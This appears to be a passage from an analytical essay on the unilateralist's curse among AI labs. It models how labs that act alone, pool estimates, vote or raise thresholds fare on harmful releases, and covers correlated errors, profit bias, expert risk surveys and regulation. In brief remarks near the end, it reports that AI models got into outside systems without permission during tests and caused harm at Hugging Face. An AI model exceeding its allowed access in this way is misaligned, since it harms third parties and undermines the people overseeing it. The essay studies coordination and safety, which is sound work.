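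Anthropic's post draws a similar distinction between pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination with government and other companies. It places Anthropic's own pauses in the first category. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause for similar reasons, arguing that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Such pauses reduce harm if they improve a lab's judgment, but they don't help when the lab has already taken its time and is still too optimistic.

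### What a lab could do alone

One lab's caution does little to prevent a harmful release by the others. If one of the five labs raises its threshold to 1.13 and the rest release on any positive estimate, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 51%. It falls to 42% if two labs raise their thresholds, 33% if three do, 21% if four do, and 8% if all five do. Even if the first lab never released anything, the chance would be 50%, because the other four could still release.

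But the world also loses very little when only one lab is cautious, since another lab would almost certainly make a good release. At +1, the chance that somebody releases stays above 99.9%. The loss is to the cautious lab's own business. So a lab that cares about the common good has a reason to be cautious before its rivals are, at least where its own release adds little to what others offer. The case is even stronger for training runs, because avoiding a dangerous run removes its accident risk whatever rivals do.

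Voting depends much more on everyone taking part. If four labs obey the majority and the fifth ignores it, the chance of a harmful release rises from 3% to 17%, about the same as for a single decision-maker. Only a law could bind a lab that refuses, and only inspection could show whether a secret run had followed the rules. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. That would make dangerous runs easier to detect but would not give anyone else a say in whether they start.

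| Form | What a lab could do tomorrow, alone | What needs rivals | What needs government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective deliberation | Publish test results, failures and evidence of benefits before a launch; give outside testers early access | Testing each other's unreleased models; discussing why estimates differ, at checkpoints as well as before a release | Clear antitrust rules for discussing launches and training plans; testers who can compare labs' results |
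| Epistemic deference | Write down its estimate before reading rivals' reports; ask what the step would be worth if they had all said no; raise its threshold; publish both estimates | Honest estimates from the other labs, and some idea of how many can take the same step | Little for releases; disclosure rules would help with secret training runs |
| Norm of restraint | Fix in advance what would stop a run and what would let it resume; hold back published weights until outsiders have reviewed the model; promise to obey a future vote | An agreed question, a list of voters, a deadline and a promise from each lab to obey | A rule that binds labs that refuse, a way to check compliance, and agreement between countries |

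## Do AI labs fit the argument's assumptions?

Pooling, voting and raised thresholds all did better than five labs acting alone, but that comparison made simplifying assumptions. The labs all wanted what was best for the world, a release did the same good or harm whichever lab made it, one lab's mistake did not make another's more likely, and good and harmful releases were equally common. Any of these assumptions may be false for real labs, and some critics doubt that conformity would help even if they all held.

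### Revenue, rivals and investors

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". He thinks neither company is acting responsibly. This is one former employee's view, but few people have worked at both companies.

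Coxon was not accusing his colleagues of indifference. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and former Google DeepMind researchers, publicly shared his concern. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that no company or country could solve the problem alone. The companies have also given things up, as when OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. But they have investors to satisfy, and Anthropic announced its latest training delay while preparing to sell shares.

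In the model, a mixed motive adds a constant to every lab's estimate. Suppose each lab unconsciously counts some of its own expected profit as public benefit, which raises its estimate by 0.5, or half a typical error. At V* = −1, the chance that at least one of five labs acting alone makes the harmful release rises from 58% to 84%. The chance rises from 8% to 23% if they use the threshold of 1.13, from 3% to 17% if they vote, and from 1% to 13% if they pool their estimates. Voting and averaging can't remove a bias that all the labs share. An official with nothing to gain, who judged no better than a single lab, would approve the release 16% of the time, about as often as a vote of the five biased labs.

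Mixed motives weaken epistemic deference the most, because each lab corrects its own estimate in private and nobody can check the correction. A lab that uses pivotal reasoning also has to imagine that all its rivals have held back, which is when a release would make it the most money. Labs cannot easily learn what their peers believe, either. Coxon says executives choose careful words for the press and express fear in private.

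Companies' lobbying is a partial test of their motives. Labs should welcome a limit that binds everyone if they race only because their rivals do, and resist it if they race for profit. The July letter on pacing came from employees, not companies. Amodei's proposed speed limit goes further, but the complaints about Anthropic's draft bill show that a company can support a general limit and still try to weaken the rules that would stop its own systems. A clearer test would be whether the labs back a specific law that would have delayed one of their own recent releases.

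### Whether it matters who goes first

Labs often argue that if they slowed down, a less careful developer would take the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption", in which a company believes its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own and concludes that the danger is greater if a rival gets there first. If the company is right, the same step is worth more when the company takes it than when a rival does, so Bostrom and colleagues' model doesn't apply as it stands.

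Suppose a release would be worth +0.5 from either of two labs with strong safeguards, and −1 from any of the other three. A single vote on whether labs may release such models has no right answer, because a yes permits three harmful releases and a no blocks two good ones. These differences between labs weaken the norm of restraint most, at least when one verdict covers every lab. The labs could vote on each release separately if they first saw evidence of each other's safeguards, which collective deliberation could supply. The differences also weaken epistemic deference, because a rival's refusal to release its own model is weaker evidence about a better-protected one.

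But a lab's belief that it is the safest is also an estimate, and it can be wrong. If all five labs believe it, at least four are mistaken. If the five are equally safe and each is as likely to overrate itself as to underrate itself, the chance that at least one thinks it is safer than the others is 97%. If that belief is enough to justify going first, some lab nearly always will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes this dynamic as a unilateralist's curse. That stretches the 2016 definition, but the selection effect is the same, because the most self-confident lab decides.

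In the summer of 2026, models from both of the companies Coxon left got into outside systems without permission during tests, so that summer's record doesn't clearly favour either company.

Who receives a model may matter more than who releases it. *The Oracle's Gambit* compares a public release with one that reaches defenders first and leaves attackers a generation behind. Using five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, it finds that the benefit of giving defenders early access depends on the gap between defenders and attackers, not on how capable the models are. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, and the figure was highest for the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. However, a panel of language models estimated the models' abilities, and the game has only one lab, so it can't compare careful developers with careless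 ones.

An independent tester could make that comparison by attacking every lab's safeguards with the same methods, inspecting their internal controls and publishing the results side by side. Until then, a lab that cites its superior safety as a reason to go first is asking others to trust its own assessment, which is the one most likely to be biased in its favor.

### When labs make the same mistake

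If all the labs overlook the same danger, asking more of them doesn't help. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this by splitting each judge's error into a shared part and a private part. The same method works for the five labs. Write lab i's error as

√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i

where W is the same for every lab, Z_i is different for each, and both follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The number ρ is the share of the variation in errors that the labs have in common. Each lab is exactly as accurate as before, so a lab deciding alone still gets it wrong 16% of the time.

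Suppose the labs share half the variance in their errors, so ρ = 0.5. Averaging their estimates cuts the private half to a fifth and leaves the shared half unchanged. The average therefore has a variance of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.77. At V* = −1, the pooled estimate is wrong if the average error is above 1, which happens 9.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the errors are independent.

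The table gives the chance of a harmful release at V* = −1, then the chance of missing a good one at V* = +1.

| How five labs decide | Independent errors | Half shared | Four-fifths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% / 0.01% | 41% / 1.5% | 30% / 5% |
| One designated lab decides | 16% / 16% | 16% / 16% | 16% / 16% |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8% / 5% | 6% / 21% | 4% / 34% |
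| Majority vote | 3% / 3% | 11% / 11% | 14% / 14% |
| Labs pool their estimates | 1% / 1% | 10% / 10% | 14% / 14% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because the most optimistic lab is less of an outlier. But they remove most of the benefit of voting and pooling. When four-fifths of the variation is shared, five labs together do only slightly better than one.

Epistemic deference does worst when the labs don't notice that their errors overlap. A threshold of 1.13 is right only for independent errors. With an overlap of four-fifths, it leads the labs to miss a third of good releases and, on average, to make slightly more mistakes than if they had all acted alone. A lab that knew how much error it shared with its rivals would lower its threshold, and if all the errors were identical, the threshold would return to zero.

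Adding more labs doesn't solve the problem either. *Odds Law* (2026) gives n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) as the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth, where γ measures how closely their votes agree. The averages in the example follow the same formula with ρ in place of γ. If half the variation is shared, five labs are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of labs is worth more than two. Even an unlimited number would approve the harmful release about 8% of the time.

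If the labs' tests all missed a new kind of danger but worked well on familiar ones, their errors would be more closely correlated when a release is harmful than when it is good. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* shows that unanimous approval can then be weak evidence of quality.

Frontier labs could end up making the same mistakes for many reasons. Staff such as Coxon move between them, they use some of the same outside evaluators, and they borrow from one another's safety frameworks. The labs may also share a bias because their most worried employees have the strongest reason to leave.

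Their AI models may also make similar judgments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the same survey question about catastrophe. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The paper warns that these judgments are not independent, since the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert polls. A lab that asked its own model for a second opinion on a release might therefore get much the same answer as its competitors would get from theirs.

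There is also some evidence that the labs' estimates are independent. OpenAI and Anthropic took different public positions on pausing in August, and lab employees disagree about whether to continue. But differences between estimates reveal only the errors that the labs don't share. Five labs could disagree widely and still have the same bias toward optimism.

Majority voting can still work when voters' judgments are somewhat correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews research begun in 1992 by the political scientist Krishna Ladha, who worked out when the majority is still more accurate than the average voter. He also showed that a majority can become more accurate when groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. This supports adding evaluators who work differently from the labs, not just more labs.

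To measure the labs' shared bias, researchers would have to compare forecasts with outcomes. If every lab recorded the misuse it expected from each release beforehand, an outside body could later check whether the labs had all been wrong in the same direction. A few years of such records might be enough to show a large shared bias.

### Whether faster AI is good on balance

The curse does harm only when the step is harmful. If nearly all releases and training runs were good, a lab that went ahead against its peers' advice would usually be right, and the principle of conformity would mostly cause delay.

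Recent surveys show that experts are far from agreeing about the danger. The largest, by the research group AI Impacts, questioned researchers in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results published that September. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 experts, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a March 2026 figure from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gathers statements by lab researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small October poll by the news site Cybernews.

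| Who | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18%; about a quarter said 25% or more |
| 272 experts | Catastrophic harm within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| Metaculus forecasters | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
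| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |
| Cybernews poll, 103 researchers | AI's long-run effect on humanity | 49% good, 29% bad |

The questions differ too much for the answers to be ranked, and people who speak publicly may not be typical. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey replied. The survey probably reached too few people at frontier labs, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its sample from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different criticism, that an earlier round promoted the idea of extinction by asking about it in this way. AI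 Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people have underrated the survey because they misunderstand its method.

None of these figures shows whether a particular release would do more good than harm. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers wanted progress over the next five years to be faster than today's, 29% wanted the current pace and 34% wanted it slower. About half also put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven thought the risk was that high and still did not want to slow down. These views can be consistent, because some may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk, and others may think that slowing down would not reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* studies how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

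*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least worry least. More information might therefore narrow the disagreement. But people who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject, and the survey results fit either explanation.

Collective deliberation is affected most here, because labs can share all their evidence and still disagree if they started with different beliefs about AI in general. In the earlier example, with one favourable test and four unfavourable ones, a lab that began with even odds ended up 3.6% confident that the release was good. A lab that began 90% sure that such releases do good would end up at 25% and still hold back. But a lab that began 99% sure would end up at 79% and go ahead. A vote or a law could restrain this lab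 without changing its beliefs.

Better evidence about the effects of past steps would help more than another survey of fears. After a staged release, researchers could count the flaws that defenders fixed during their early access and the attacks that later used the model. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg column, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and the public for specific forecasts about AI and then scores their accuracy. The scores could show whose general optimism or pessimism deserves more trust, although they can't test a forecast of extinction.

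### Mavericks and whistleblowers

Bostrom and colleagues raise the historical objection themselves. They admit that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed the principle, because much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. Their 2013 working paper gave the example of Galileo and called the implication that he should have obeyed the Church "embarrassing". In a note, they add that his case may not fit the argument's assumptions, since it is unclear that many others could have done what he did, or that everyone involved cared only about the common good.

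Bostrom and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, since many separate gambles on science could amount to one large gamble that happened to turn out well. In that case the principle would still be good advice today. Or people may have deferred too much to authority, and the curse usefully counteracted this. If they still do, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think this deference has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for originality.

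*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the bias toward conformity is still strong. People conform by instinct, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters, sometimes just by withholding money or promotion. Finding a better way of doing things is hard in any case. The essay concludes that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that people who want to stop a step should argue from the specific harm it would do. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, by zachfreitasgroff, makes a milder point, that if people already conform about as much as they should, deliberately following the principle would make them conform too much.

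Its list of heroes is less persuasive than it looks. The curse applies to people with the same goal, so it is no argument against what Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman did, because they acted against people who did not share their aims. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, is remembered for holding back. Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands despite prevailing medical opinion, is a much better example, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But he could test his idea in one hospital and stop if it failed.

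The pressures in the essay also apply differently at AI labs. An employee who wants to slow down may risk a job or a promotion, but the company gains customers and investment by moving first. So the pressure probably falls on people who object to a release, not on the lab that makes it. The essay accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says their dangers are already widely understood. The surveys suggest that the dangers of AI are not widely understood.

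One reply to the essay suggests the compromise "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." It says people should form their own opinions, because agreement between independent thinkers is stronger evidence, but combine those opinions before an important decision. This favours the norm of restraint, under which a lab keeps its own view. Epistemic deference is more vulnerable to the historical objection, because a dissenter who gives up a correct belief may never prove it.

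Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers remains the hardest case for the principle. Bostrom and colleagues' defence depends on giving a vote to people other than the insiders. Another reply to the essay adds that many of those insiders were poor judges of the common good because they had taken part in what the papers revealed.

Widening the electorate seems to have the opposite effect for AI. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a September 2026 poll for Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and 31% to 40% wanted to continue. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that many people in several of these countries would accept falling behind others if that made AI safer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that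 Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

These polls asked about the general pace of AI, and the respondents had not seen any lab's evidence, so they don't show how an informed public would vote on one release. But the reply that defends Ellsberg doesn't similarly support a lab that wants to go ahead against its peers' advice. A fairer test of the historical objection would list every step that most peers opposed in one field and period, including the forgotten ones, and compare the steps that were taken with those that were not.

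### Institutions that already restrain people

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life. He writes that a single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulphates, but seems very unlikely to do so over the world's objections. Countries already handle such questions through long negotiations, in which they share information and estimates of the benefits. Institutions built to solve other problems can therefore limit the curse too.

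He gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer program to find a promising molecule against malaria, but the program also warns of possible side effects. Many competitors are doing similar searches. The researcher should almost certainly still pass the molecule on, because later stages of drug testing exist to catch such problems. Markets likewise need entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs fail, but society gains from their attempts.

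Armstrong lists three situations in which these protections are missing:

- Very rare disasters. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on ordinary safety reviews, which nobody had designed for such risks.
- Weak regulation. In the 1920s, governments had no effective way to catch the harm from lead in petrol, so its designer should have been much more careful.
- New technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A large company can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators can't easily withdraw it, while they can more easily stop a small one.

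He gives future AI, not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three at once. Ten years later, the gap in regulation is smaller, but European and American regulatory powers over AI still mostly apply after a model exists, not before a training run. The surveys also support treating AI as a possible source of extreme disasters, though their estimates of the likelihood differ.

In the malaria example, a molecule does nothing while it waits for the next test, so an early mistake does little harm. An AI model can cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so the missing checks would have to begin before or during training. If governments built such checks, labs could follow the norm of restraint by obeying them, and would have less need to deliberate together or adjust their own estimates. If regulators or outside testers repeatedly stopped harmful steps that a lab had approved,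 before any damage occurred, that would be a good sign that the checks worked.
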